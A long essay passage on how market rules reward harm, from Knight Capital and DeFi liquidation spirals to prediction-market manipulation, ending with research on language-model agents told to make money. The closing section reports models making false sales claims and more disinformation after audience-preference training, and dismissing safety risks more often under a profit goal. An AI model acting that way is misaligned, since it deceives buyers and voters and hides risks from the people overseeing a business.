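In 45 minutes, Knight tried to fill 212 customer orders and made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which started Power Peg on those as well.

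Knight's trades also moved prices for other traders, some of whom got worse prices as a result and some better. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades while the price moved by over 10 per cent. Knight's parent company merged with another trading firm in July 2013, and the SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million that October.

Power Peg had no objective to maximise. Stopping would have served an agent built to maximise its balance, since Knight was losing about $10 million a minute. This difference affects who will prevent the harm. A fault like Knight's costs the owner money, so the owner has a strong reason to install an automatic stop and do the better testing that would have saved Knight. When a bot profits from a sandwich attack, the software is working as intended, so the owner has a reason to keep it running, and better testing would only make it more reliable.

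### A liquidation spiral, step by step

Loan contracts on a blockchain can force borrowers to sell when they would rather wait, and each forced sale can trigger another. The fund in 2010, by contrast, chose to sell.

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH and 1,800,000 dollar tokens, so one ETH costs $1,800. Four borrowers have each deposited 100 ETH in a lending contract that allows debt of up to 80 per cent of the collateral's value. The contract's oracle takes the ETH price from this pool. For simplicity, assume that there are no fees and that liquidators seize all the collateral of any loan over the limit and immediately sell it into the pool.

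The first borrower owes $144,000, which is 80 per cent of the value of 100 ETH at $1,800, so any fall in the price puts the loan over the limit. Selling the 100 ETH raises the pool's ETH reserve to 1,100. The product of the reserves has to stay at 1,800,000,000, so the dollar reserve falls to 1,636,364, and the new price is 1,636,364 / 1,100 = $1,488. This is below the second borrower's limit of $1,500, so the second loan is now over the limit too.

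| Loan | Debt | Price at which liquidation starts | Sale of 100 ETH raises | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $144,000 | $1,800 | $163,636 | $1,488 |
| Second | $120,000 | $1,500 | $136,364 | $1,250 |
| Third | $104,000 | $1,300 | $115,385 | $1,065 |
| Fourth | $88,000 | $1,100 | $98,901 | $918 |

ETH's price in the pool has fallen by almost half, though nothing outside the loans has changed. All four lenders get their money back. The borrowers lose their ETH near the bottom of the market, and anyone else who has to sell in those minutes also gets a low price.

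Lenders lose money if a loan is large compared with the pool. Selling a fraction f of the pool's ETH raises an average of P / (1 + f) per ETH, where P is the price before the sale, and lowers the price to P / (1 + f)². The debt is 0.8P per ETH, so the sale covers it only if f is at most 0.25. If the first borrower had deposited 300 ETH and owed $432,000, the sale would have raised only $415,385.

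Arbitrage bots are the main force slowing such a spiral. If ETH still costs $1,800 on other exchanges, the bots will buy it from the pool at $1,488 and push the pool's price back up. Many lending contracts also use oracles that combine prices from several exchanges, so a price drop in one pool cannot set off the sequence. Arbitrage fails to slow the spiral when prices are falling on all the exchanges together, or when the bots run out of money or cannot get their transactions into a block.

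### MakerDAO, March 2020

Bots failed in MakerDAO's auctions on 12 March 2020, when investors around the world were selling because of the pandemic and ETH lost more than 40 per cent of its value in a day. MakerDAO, a lending service on Ethereum, lent a stablecoin called Dai against ETH. When a loan exceeded the limit for its collateral, MakerDAO's contracts auctioned the collateral in lots of up to 50 ETH. Bots called keepers bid for it in Dai, and a bid won if nobody beat it within ten minutes. The auctions had no minimum price, because MakerDAO relied on keepers to compete.

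So many people were trying to trade that day that network fees soared. Many keepers still offered their usual fee, so their bids got stuck in the queue. Others ran out of Dai. A few keepers paid enough to get their bids through and won about $8.3 million of ETH by bidding zero or close to it.

For example, a borrower might have deposited 50 ETH worth $6,500 and owed $4,333, the most that Maker allowed. In a normal auction, Maker would have recovered the debt plus a 13 per cent penalty, and the borrower would have got back about $1,600 of ETH. If a keeper won with a bid of zero, it got all the ETH, Maker lost the $4,333 and the borrower got nothing back. Maker covered a total shortfall of more than $5 million by creating and selling new MKR, its voting token, at the expense of existing holders. MKR holders later voted against compensating the borrowers.

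Bots didn't cause the fall in ETH. Borrowing made people vulnerable to it, but most of this loss came from the design of Maker's auctions, which let a lone keeper (a bidding bot) take collateral for nothing. The keepers that bid zero did what a revenue-maximising agent would do under those rules. Keepers whose transactions were stuck in the queue mattered just as much, because a single working rival could have bid the price up. Maker has since replaced the auctions.

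### Terra, May 2022

The Terra blockchain had a stablecoin, TerraUSD (UST), that its issuer did not back with dollars. Instead, anyone could swap one UST for $1 worth of newly created LUNA, Terra's other token, or $1 worth of LUNA for one UST. If UST fell to $0.98, a bot could buy it, swap it for $1 worth of LUNA, sell the LUNA and keep two cents. Its purchases would push UST back towards $1.

This arbitrage works only as long as people want LUNA. Suppose that buyers value all LUNA together at M dollars, however many tokens exist, and that holders redeem R dollars of UST a little at a time. Each redemption creates more LUNA and lowers its price, so the next one has to create more still. The number of tokens grows by a factor of

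e^(R/M)

and the price falls by the same factor. If R is $5 billion and M is $20 billion, LUNA loses 22 per cent. If M is only $2.5 billion, LUNA loses 86 per cent. The assumption of a fixed M is also generous, since few people want to own a token whose supply is exploding.

In early May 2022, about 18 billion UST were in circulation and LUNA had a total market value of over $20 billion. Roughly three-quarters of the UST was in Anchor, a lending service that paid nearly 20 per cent interest. From 7 May, large holders began to withdraw and sell. UST slipped below $1, redemptions rose, and within a week the number of LUNA tokens had grown from about 350 million to 6.5 trillion. LUNA fell from around $80 to a tiny fraction of a cent. Together, the two tokens lost more than $40 billion in market value. That is more than people had paid in, since many had bought LUNA at lower prices.

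Small savers lost the most relative to their wealth. *Anatomy of a Run* (Liu, Makarov and Schoar, 2023) traced the withdrawals on the ledger and found that larger and more experienced investors withdrew first, while many smaller ones stayed or bought more. It found no evidence that a single attacker had caused the collapse.

The arbitrage bots at Terra made the trades that its designers intended. People making the same trades by hand would have produced much the same outcome, perhaps a little later. Most of the blame belongs to the design and the interest rate that attracted so many deposits. Deception made the design look safer than it was. When Terra's founder, Do Kwon, pleaded guilty to fraud in a US court in August 2025, he admitted hiding a trading firm's part in restoring the price of UST after an earlier fall in 2021. Investors had believed that the algorithm alone restored the price.

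### 10 October 2025

Much cryptocurrency trading uses leverage, which lets traders take positions larger than their deposits. A trader might deposit $10,000 at an exchange and take a position worth $100,000. A 10 per cent fall in the price would use up the deposit, so the exchange's software sells the position shortly before that point. The sale lowers the price for the next trader, just as in the ETH pool.

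On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 to about $105,000, and many smaller tokens fell much further. Bitcoin's fall was enough to wipe out anyone who had bought at the top with more than about sevenfold leverage. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of liquidations in 24 hours, affecting about 1.6 million traders.

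The $19 billion is the total size of the positions that exchanges closed, although it is often reported as a loss. If leverage had averaged tenfold, traders would have put up about $1.9 billion of their own money for those positions. The true loss is unknown. CoinGlass's count may also be too low, because some exchanges publish only part of their liquidations.

Traders with too much leverage bore most of the losses, but two features of the exchanges spread them to more cautious people. Binance, the largest exchange, valued some collateral assets at the prices on its own market. One of them, a dollar-pegged token called USDe, fell to about $0.65 on Binance while it stayed near $1 elsewhere. Binance then counted $10,000 of USDe collateral as $6,500, so a trader could lose a position that was otherwise sound. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation. Several exchanges also ran short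 of buyers for the positions they were closing, so they forcibly closed profitable positions on the other side. Someone who had bet against a token to protect an investment in it could lose that protection during the crash.

Leverage was the main cause, since the tariff news alone would have hurt far fewer people. It is harder to say how much the bots contributed. Automatic liquidation sped up the selling, and many market makers' programs stopped offering to buy. But lenders need some way to close bad loans, and human market makers might have withdrawn too. Most of the trading took place on private exchanges, so outside researchers lack the kind of account records that Kirilenko and colleagues used to study the 2010 crash.

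### Could a program learn to cause a crash?

Bots profited from some of these collapses, but there is little sign that any of them acted to cause one. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warns that more advanced trading models "might learn that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and then act to make such events more likely.

The four loans above show how this could pay. Suppose ETH costs $1,820 in the pool, just above the first borrower's limit, and the pool holds 1,000 ETH and 1,820,000 dollar tokens. A bot sells 6 ETH for $10,855. This lowers the price to $1,798, and all four liquidations follow. ETH now costs $921, so the bot buys back its 6 ETH for $5,548. It makes $5,307, nearly half the value of what it sold, and the borrowers lose 400 ETH of collateral. A learning algorithm could find this strategy by accident, without any information about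 loans or borrowers. It would only need to sell at the right moment once, record the profit and try again.

The Bank gave no example of a model that had learned this. It said the danger could arise if firms gave advanced models more autonomy to trade, and it found little such autonomy at the time. High-frequency trading firms and some hedge funds were experimenting with neural networks, but mostly within fixed rules and with people involved. Two obstacles were a shortage of good data in many markets and the risk of large losses when a model met conditions unlike those in its training. In a survey of UK financial firms, 55 per cent of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. The survey did not cover anonymous bots on a blockchain, which can start trading without anyone's approval.

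The Bank was also concerned about crashes that no program is trying to cause. If many firms use the same few models or data sources, they may build up similar positions and then sell at the same time, and no firm has a reason to consider how its own sales affect the others. AI could also reduce this danger, since better risk management might leave fewer firms exposed to a sudden fall and investment managers might offer clients more varied portfolios. The net effect will depend on how firms use the models. So far, the clearest evidence of language-model agents causing a market to collapse comes from simulations such as Agent Bazaar.

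In April 2026, after a parliamentary committee had asked for AI-specific stress tests, the Bank of England said it was analysing a range of scenarios (PYMNTS, *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*). That June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, warned that trading agents could amplify price swings if they reacted in unison, and that new regulation might be necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). The Bank was also exploring "kill switches" for trading (Computer Weekly, 2026, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*).

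*Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November 2026 that trading agents could collude. The Bank had already named this danger in its 2025 report. The committee's November 2026 assessment examined agents at different institutions that respond to similar information or to each other. The committee was concerned that these agents could make markets more volatile and leave sellers short of buyers, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Sellers in the E-mini market ran short of buyers in 2010, when the programs involved were much simpler.

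## When do a market's own rules pay for harm?

The bot that sells 6 ETH to trigger four liquidations makes $5,307 whoever owns it, and a person could make the same trades by hand. The profit comes from a rule that uses the price in one pool to determine when other people lose their collateral, so anyone who wants a profit has an incentive to make these trades.

In general, a rule invites harm when

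B > C + pF

where B is the payout from causing an outcome, C is the cost of causing it, p is the chance of a penalty and F is the size of that penalty. With a 10 per cent chance of a $20,000 fine, the expected penalty for the ETH trade is $2,000 and the trade still pays. At the same odds, only a fine above $53,000 would deter it.

The costs and risks vary from person to person. An employee with the right password can cause some outcomes for almost nothing, and the owner of an anonymous wallet may have little fear of a fine. If a market is open to everyone, the safety of a rule therefore depends on the participant with the strongest incentive to cause harm. Many people would also weigh the guilt they would feel, but a mindless optimiser would not.

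### Bitcoin pays for computation

Under a scheme called proof of work, Bitcoin's computers, called miners, compete to add each block by guessing numbers until one finds a number that passes a test. The winner receives 3.125 new bitcoin and the fees in the block. The network adjusts the test's difficulty so that a miner wins about every ten minutes. That produces about 144 blocks and 450 new bitcoin a day. At the price of $58,576 shown in CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* (2026), a day's new bitcoin was worth $26.4 million on 30 November 2026.

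Miners as a group can therefore spend about $26.4 million a day, plus the fees they collect, before they lose money. Adding machines makes the test harder but doesn't produce more bitcoin, so each machine earns less. Miners still have a reason to keep adding them until the reward barely covers their costs.

Miners' margins are now very thin. CoinLab puts a miner's revenue at $25.70 a day for each petahash per second (a quadrillion guesses per second). Antminer S19 XPs, a common model, use about 516 kilowatt-hours a day to produce that much computation, so they cover their electricity bill only if power costs less than 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The break-even price for the same model was about 12 cents at the end of 2024 and 7.7 cents in mid-December 2025, according to ITC.ua's *Хешрейт биткоина упал на рекордные 4%* (2026).

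If miners spent all $26.4 million a day on electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, they would use about 192 terawatt-hours a year. Actual use is probably lower because they also pay for machines, buildings and staff. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated in 2025 that Bitcoin used about 138 terawatt-hours a year, roughly 0.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and caused emissions equal to about 40 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If each tonne does $100 of damage, Bitcoin does $4 billion of damage a year, and miners pay for none of it unless a government charges them.

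Miners' energy use should fall when the reward falls. Frances (2026), in *Bitcoin News Today*, cites an estimate by the investment firm CoinShares that listed mining companies spent about $79,995 in cash to produce one bitcoin in late 2025. Few of them could sustain that spending at a bitcoin price of $58,576. The reward will also halve to 1.5625 bitcoin a block in 2028. But the electricity may go to another use, since CoinShares expects listed miners to earn as much as 70 per cent of their revenue from AI infrastructure by the end of 2026.

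### Does the spending buy security?

Bitcoin's defenders reply that the computation protects the ledger. To reverse a payment, an attacker has to build a replacement chain of blocks faster than everyone else extends the real one, which takes more than half of the network's computing power. If honest miners spend $26.4 million a day, the attacker has to spend at about the same rate, or $1.1 million an hour. If the attack destroyed confidence in bitcoin, any specialised machines the attacker had bought might also lose most of their value.

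The economist Eric Budish pointed out in 2018 that proof-of-work security is expensive to scale. The reward to miners has to grow in proportion to the amount an attacker could steal, so protecting payments ten times as large takes about ten times the spending. The need to deter attackers justifies paying for some form of security, but not necessarily for electricity.

In September 2022, Ethereum stopped rewarding miners for computation, a system called proof of work, and began rewarding validators, who deposit ether as a stake and can lose part of it if they break the rules. The Crypto Carbon Ratings Institute estimated that the network's electricity use fell from about 23 terawatt-hours a year to 0.0026. Validators still compete for rewards, but by locking up ether, which causes no pollution. Supporters of proof of work object that the new system gives the most influence to whoever already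 owns the most ether.

No single miner could have achieved this cut. A miner who switches off to protect the climate leaves the reward for the others, who can add machines until total electricity use is nearly as high as before.

### Contracts that pay if something happens

A prediction market sells shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. If a share costs 5 cents, traders seem to think the event has about a 5 per cent chance.

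Suppose a market lists a contract on whether a company will delay a software release. A trader who buys 200,000 "delayed" shares at 5 cents each pays $10,000 and receives $200,000 if the release is late. An engineer on the project could make $190,000 on this trade by introducing a bug, and so could an outsider who can take the company's servers offline.

The saboteur does not need to be sure of success. For N shares bought at price a, interference pays on average if

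N(s − a) > C + pF

where s is the chance of the event after the interference. If sabotage raises the chance of a delay from 5 to 60 per cent, it is worth $110,000. Raising the chance to just 10 per cent is still worth $10,000.

However, the saboteur needs someone to sell those shares, and in a small market, buying them pushes the price up. If the average price were 20 cents, the shares would cost $40,000 and the gain would fall to $160,000. The company might also take a sudden jump in the price as a warning.

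The sellers also have $190,000 at stake, so they have as much reason to help the company release on time. But they are usually scattered strangers with no access to the project, and because one person can delay the software, protecting it means guarding against everyone. Life insurance raised a similar problem, because a policy on a stranger's life is a bet on that person's death. In 1774, Britain banned people from insuring lives in which they had no legitimate interest.

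### Pressure on the people who report the facts

One person can easily decide the outcome of some contracts at no cost. Bettors had staked about $84,000 on which words would come up in an October 2025 earnings call at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. At the end of the call, the company's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he had been following the bets and read out a list of the words. This did little harm beyond the losses of some bettors.

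Bettors may be able to influence a payout by getting the report of an event changed. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, Fabian (2026) describes the response to his report for The Times of Israel that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the town of Beit Shemesh on 10 March. Users of Polymarket, a prediction market that accepts cryptocurrency, had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Intercepted missiles did not count, so people who had bet on "No" wanted him to write that only fragments had landed.

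The pressure on Fabian began with polite emails asking for a correction. Somebody then circulated a forged reply in which he appeared to agree. A bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings if he could persuade Fabian to change the report. Finally, a man calling himself Haim sent threats that mentioned Fabian's parents, siblings and neighbourhood. He wrote that if Fabian made them lose $900,000, they would spend at least that much to "finish" him.

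Fabian left the report unchanged and went to the police, though he told the Washington Post in an interview reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he had considered revising it. Polymarket condemned the threats, said it had banned the accounts involved and promised to give their details to the authorities.

There is no sign that software wrote any of these messages. But a language-model agent can easily produce emails, forged screenshots and repeated demands, so such agents could lower C for this kind of pressure.

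Bets can depend on maps as well as articles. In November 2025, the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, admitted that somebody had made an unauthorised edit to its map of the fighting in Ukraine. The edit, which the institute later removed, showed a Russian advance near the town of Myrnohrad just before bets that depended on the map were due to settle. The institute did not say that the person responsible had placed a bet, so this is weaker evidence than the threats to Fabian.

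Bettors can also target the body that settles a dispute. Polymarket sends contested outcomes to UMA, an oracle whose token holders vote on what happened. When Protos' *Polymarket users try manipulate Israeli journalist with death threats, report* appeared, two earlier rounds on the Beit Shemesh contract had come out as "Yes" and the contract was awaiting such a vote. In March 2025, UMA voters settled a contract worth about $7 million as if Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, which it had not yet done. Users blamed a single holder with about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket accepted that the outcome was unexpected but gave no refunds. Such voting is secure only if buying enough votes to decide the outcome costs more than the buyer can win by doing so.

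### Inside information and bets on disasters

People with secret information can profit without influencing the event they bet on. Fabian reports that Israeli prosecutors indicted a military reservist and a civilian in February 2026 for betting with classified information before the war with Iran in June 2025. According to Orato World's *Prediction markets pay dividends on war & people’s misery* (2026), US prosecutors charged a special forces soldier who took part in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, with using classified intelligence to win more than $400,000 on Polymarket. Both cases allege misuse of secret information rather than interference, but a soldier who helps to plan an operation may be able to influence its timing, and a large early bet could alert the enemy.

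Other contracts have drawn criticism for their subject. Polymarket users traded more than $650,000 on whether a nuclear weapon would go off by certain dates before the company closed the market, according to Realtid's *Pressades att ändra nyhet*. The company also withdrew a contract on an explosion during a space launch, according to ReadWrite's *Death threats over Polymarket bet spark scrutiny*. The nuclear contract may be offensive, but its payout condition creates little incentive to cause harm, because nobody would start a nuclear war for winnings of that size.

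A contract with far less money in it can be more dangerous if its outcome depends on a few ordinary people. For nearly three weeks in autumn 2026, Polymarket let users bet on whether any of seven men would face a felony sex charge. A former Cornell University student had filed a civil lawsuit against the men, saying that several of them had raped her, according to Defector's *Polymarket Was Allowing Bets On Sexual Assault Cases* (2026). A bettor could try to influence that outcome by intimidating a witness, though there is no report that anyone did.

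### The case for prediction markets

The argument for these markets is that they pay people for being right. A trader who thinks a 5-cent share is worth 20 cents can profit by buying it, and the purchase moves the price towards 20 cents. The price can then combine information that no single forecaster has.

Elections provide good evidence for this. Berg, Nelson and Rietz compared the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, with 964 polls from five US presidential elections and found that the market was closer to the final result 74 per cent of the time. In a laboratory experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter, some traders had a financial reason to push the price in one direction. The others expected this and traded against them, so prices stayed about as accurate as before.

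The experiment tested attempts to distort a price, but did not allow traders to change the event itself. Competition offers no similar protection against traders who do. If a saboteur delays the software, the high price of "delayed" shares turns out to be correct, so a market can be accurate and still be harmful.

Masnick (2026), in *prediction markets*, accepts that such markets could provide valuable insight but argues that Polymarket and its rival Kalshi distort information instead. He cites a Wall Street Journal investigation into influencers who promoted Polymarket with faked winning bets. This is a fair criticism of the companies, though it provides little evidence of how accurate their prices are.

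The case for a contract is strongest when nobody can easily influence its result. Changing the result of a national election usually means persuading or deceiving many thousands of voters, whereas the missile contract depended heavily on a sentence by one reporter. The public also learned almost nothing from the missile contract, because the missile had already landed when the pressure on him began.

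### Mango Markets: a trade or a fraud?

Mango Markets was a trading and lending service on the Solana blockchain. It let users borrow against gains on open positions. Its oracle took the price of the service's own token, MNGO, from a few exchanges where little MNGO traded.

In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg put about $10 million into two Mango accounts. One account sold contracts on about 480 million MNGO to the other, at roughly 4 cents per token. He then bought MNGO on the exchanges that supplied prices to the oracle, and the token's price rose more than tenfold in under an hour. At a price of 50 cents, the buying account had a paper gain of about $220 million. The selling account had an equal loss, but he could abandon that account. Eisenberg borrowed about $110 million of other users' deposits against the gain, and the price of MNGO soon collapsed.

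He called this a successful and legal trading strategy. He later returned $67 million, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* (2025). His conduct suggests he did not always regard manipulation as fair play. Prosecutors pointed out that in July 2022 he had sued the founder of another blockchain project for allegedly manipulating its token's price, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Fraud Conviction Undercuts Exchange Code Defense*.

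A New York jury convicted Eisenberg in April 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. On 23 May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions, for different reasons:

- He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had not shown that New York was the right place for the trial. They could try him again on these charges, as Bloomberg Law notes.
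- He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because he found no false statement to Mango. The service had no terms of use, and nothing in the evidence showed that its "borrow" function required anyone to repay. Its software also measured the collateral itself, so Eisenberg had not misstated its value.

The ruling does not establish that everything the code allows is legal. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that a platform's code can define what its users may expect from each other, but the court did not accept this as a defence for trades on other platforms. It judged the MNGO purchases there by their effect on the wider market. Borrowing from Mango may therefore have been lawful even if pushing up the price of MNGO elsewhere was not.

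Prosecutors appealed the wire fraud acquittal in a brief dated 22 December 2025, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. They argued that "borrow" ordinarily implies an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and maintain a minimum level of collateral. They also compared Mango's algorithm to banks' loan-approval software. The comparison has some force, because a person can defraud a bank by deceiving its software. But a bank's customer normally signs a promise to repay, and the judge found no such promise here. The appeal appears to be undecided.

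The acquittal of the Peraire-Bueno brothers in 2026 also depended on the lack of a material false statement. If such rulings stand, exploiting a service without written terms will carry a lower expected penalty in the United States. A service could respond by publishing terms that explicitly require repayment, but this would help only against people the authorities can identify. In the 2026 trial over the theft of about $53 million from the exchange Uranium Finance, the defence told jurors that the government could not show "whose fingers were on the keyboard", according to Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told*.

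### Contracts that pay for crimes

*The Ring of Gyges* (Juels, Kosba and Shi, 2016) considers smart contracts that, unlike Mango's, are intended to pay for a crime. When someone hires a stranger to break the law, the client may refuse to pay or the criminal may take the money and do nothing, and neither can go to court. A smart contract could hold the payment and release it only on proof that the crime had taken place.

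"The Ring of Gyges: Investigating the Future of Criminal Smart Contracts" examines contracts that reward leaking secrets, stealing cryptographic keys and committing physical crimes, including murder. To work, such a contract must prevent either criminal from cheating the other. The paper concludes that this was already practical for some digital crimes. A contract for a physical crime would need an oracle to report that the crime had happened. The paper was published so that others could develop defences early, and it suggests systems in which a group of trustees could disable a criminal contract.

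The idea has so far mattered mainly as a warning. There seems to be no well-documented case of a smart contract paying for a killing. One obstacle is that the contract needs an oracle, whose operator can refuse to report on crimes. A public ledger also gives investigators a record of the payment.

A prediction market can unintentionally create a cruder version of the same incentive. A killer who had bought shares in a public figure's death would collect without having to prove who did it. ReadWrite reports that several US senators have urged the futures regulator to act against such "death contracts". Kalshi limits payouts when a leader leaves office by dying, and it applied this rule to its contract on Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The decision angered bettors who had expected a full payout, but the rule removes much of the reward for an assassination.

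### Tokens that reward stunts

Anyone can launch a "meme coin" on pump.fun, a website for creating tokens on Solana. A meme coin has no use beyond speculation, and its price depends mostly on attention. In the site's original design, a formula like that of an automated market maker sets the price of each new token, starting with 1,073 million tokens and 30 SOL, Solana's currency. The SOL is notional and only sets the opening price.

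Suppose a creator spends 1 SOL on the first 34.6 million tokens. The creator then does something shocking on camera, and viewers buy tokens with another 60 SOL. Under the formula, these purchases raise the price by the same amount whatever the viewers' reasons for buying. Ignoring fees, the creator can now sell for 8.1 SOL. The profit of 7.1 SOL, worth about $500 at the end of November 2026, comes entirely from the viewers.

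Some people have hurt themselves for rewards of this kind. In May 2024, a man promoting a pump.fun token was severely burned in a livestreamed fireworks stunt. After the site added its own livestreams, users threatened on camera to harm themselves or animals unless their tokens reached a target value. Pump.fun suspended livestreams in November 2024 and brought them back in 2025 with moderation rules. At least some of the threats were staged, which is to be expected under this payout condition because a convincing fake earns as much as a real injury and does less harm.

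Strangers can also be the targets. In summer 2025, people threw sex toys onto the court during several women's professional basketball games in the United States. A group that had launched a meme coin shortly before the incidents began claimed responsibility for some of them. Police arrested at least two men, but it is unclear whether either was connected with the group. Holders of the coin could benefit without throwing anything, because every incident that reached the news advertised the coin to new buyers.

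## What do language-model agents do when told to make money?

Unlike a simple script, a language model might turn down a profitable trade that hurts someone, because its training data includes many people objecting to lies and cheating. Researchers have tested whether that restraint holds when a model is told to win customers or make money. In many simulations, models misled buyers, suppliers or rivals, but the rate varied widely between models, and some did better commercially without behaving worse.

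### Training on what sells

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

For each of 1,024 items, a model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, chose between them and gave reasons. One training method taught the model to reproduce the version that most of the audience preferred. A second method, text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's reasons. The researchers then set each trained model against its untrained self on 1,024 new items, and GPT-4o searched the messages for false or harmful content. The results for text feedback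 were:

| Setting | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

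In one case, the trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. For Qwen, populist rhetoric in campaign statements rose from 26.7 to 29.9 per cent, and posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour rose from 1.6 to 1.9 per cent.

The paper's best-known figures are weaker evidence than they look, because its summary mostly pairs results from different models or training methods. The 6.3 per cent rise in sales and the 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing come from different training methods. For elections, the summary pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. Only the social media figures, 7.5 per cent more engagement and 188.6 per cent more disinformation, come from the same model and method.

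The 14.0 per cent rise is also only about three extra flagged pitches in a thousand. GPT-4o graded each set of pitches three times, and in two of the three gradings it flagged 2.54 per cent both before and after training. A repeat with a second simulated audience, described by age, income and education instead of biographies, gives better evidence. Llama's rate of false sales claims rose from 2.44 to 3.58 per cent after training, and every grading after training was higher than every grading before it. Populism rose with both audiences, but with the second, election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

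After training, Llama's social media posts got more engagement, while the share with false claims fell by more than a quarter. This shows that success and honesty can increase together, though El and Zou give no firm explanation for the exception.

### What one sentence about profit changes

An owner can also shift a model's judgement without training it. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, Eric So (2026) gave eight models the job of financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each model read one document with an ambiguous warning sign. In one, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four in successive quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that the total was still below the threshold for reporting to the board. The others described a cluster of near misses on one shift and a chemical on the border between two hazard categories.

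The experiment compared three versions of the instructions. The first had no profit goal. The second added that the model's main objective was to maximise the company's profitability, and that it should neither escalate routine matters nor miss serious ones. The third also listed the costs of both errors. The experiment ran every combination of model, document and instructions 50 times, for a total of 3,600 trials.

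The models recommended telling the board in 74.4 per cent of trials without a profit goal. With one, they did so in 60.5 per cent, or 66.0 per cent if the instructions listed both costs. The share of judgements that dismissed the risk rose by 6.8 and 5.4 percentage points respectively. More than 99 per cent of the models' written reasoning acknowledged the risk, but the profit goal changed how they argued about money. The share of reasoning that cited costs such as legal liability as grounds for escalating fell from 56.0 to 46.1 per cent, while the share that used financial arguments to dismiss the risk rose from 24.2 to 36.1 per cent.

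The effect varied widely between models. OpenAI's o4-mini dismissed the risk 20.7 percentage points more often when given the profit goal, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 hardly changed. In a small follow-up, o4-mini's shift shrank to about 3 percentage points when it had more room to reason.

One could object that the models simply did as they were told. The paper responds that companies will routinely give such instructions and would not endorse the results. It also argues that a model merely following directions should have become more cautious when given an equally forceful safety objective, but that objective moved judgements by only 0.6 points. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because all versions of the instructions already told the models to escalate worrying safety trends, so a safety objective may have added little.

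In a separate experiment with four models, the paper compared the safety objective with eight others. The results suggest that owners may not solve the problem by adding a few words about safety to a profit objective. An objective that combined profit with safety still moved judgements 6.4 points towards dismissal, compared with 8.3 for profit alone, though the 6.4-point shift narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

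These trials measure judgement rather than honesty, because the documents were deliberately borderline and a competent person could have read them either way. According to So, every model escalated the danger when it was obvious, whatever the model's objective.

### A price war and a seller with many names

A market of agents can fail its customers even if no agent deceives anyone. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates a market called The Crash, in which five firms run by the same model sell one product for 365 days. Each firm starts with $500, pays $1 for each unit and $2 a day in overheads, and sets its price and stock daily. About 30 buyers arrive each day, compare a few firms and buy from the cheapest.

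When buyers compared three firms, those run by Gemini 3 Flash undercut each other until they were selling below cost, and 87 per cent went bankrupt across three runs. The average price ended at $3.42, because a lone survivor could charge what it liked. With GPT-5.4, 67 per cent went bankrupt and the final price was $3.69. None of Claude Sonnet 4.6's firms failed, and they charged $1.94. The pricing experiments described earlier showed the opposite danger, with language models keeping prices high from the start.

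The researchers then told some firms to hold their price above cost and not to follow rivals' price cuts. With Gemini, this cut bankruptcies to 7 per cent, but only if all five firms had the instruction. If buyers compared all five firms, more than 65 per cent of firms still failed with every model. Price-cutting may not be the only cause of these failures. Under the simulation's profit formula, each firm loses 5 per cent of its cash to a tax every day, which is harsher than what most real shops face. A firm with no sales would use up its $500 in about 51 days.

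Stability also costs buyers money, and a cartel would benefit from giving its members the same instruction. In the stable markets, prices settled between 1.45 and 2.69 times the unit cost.

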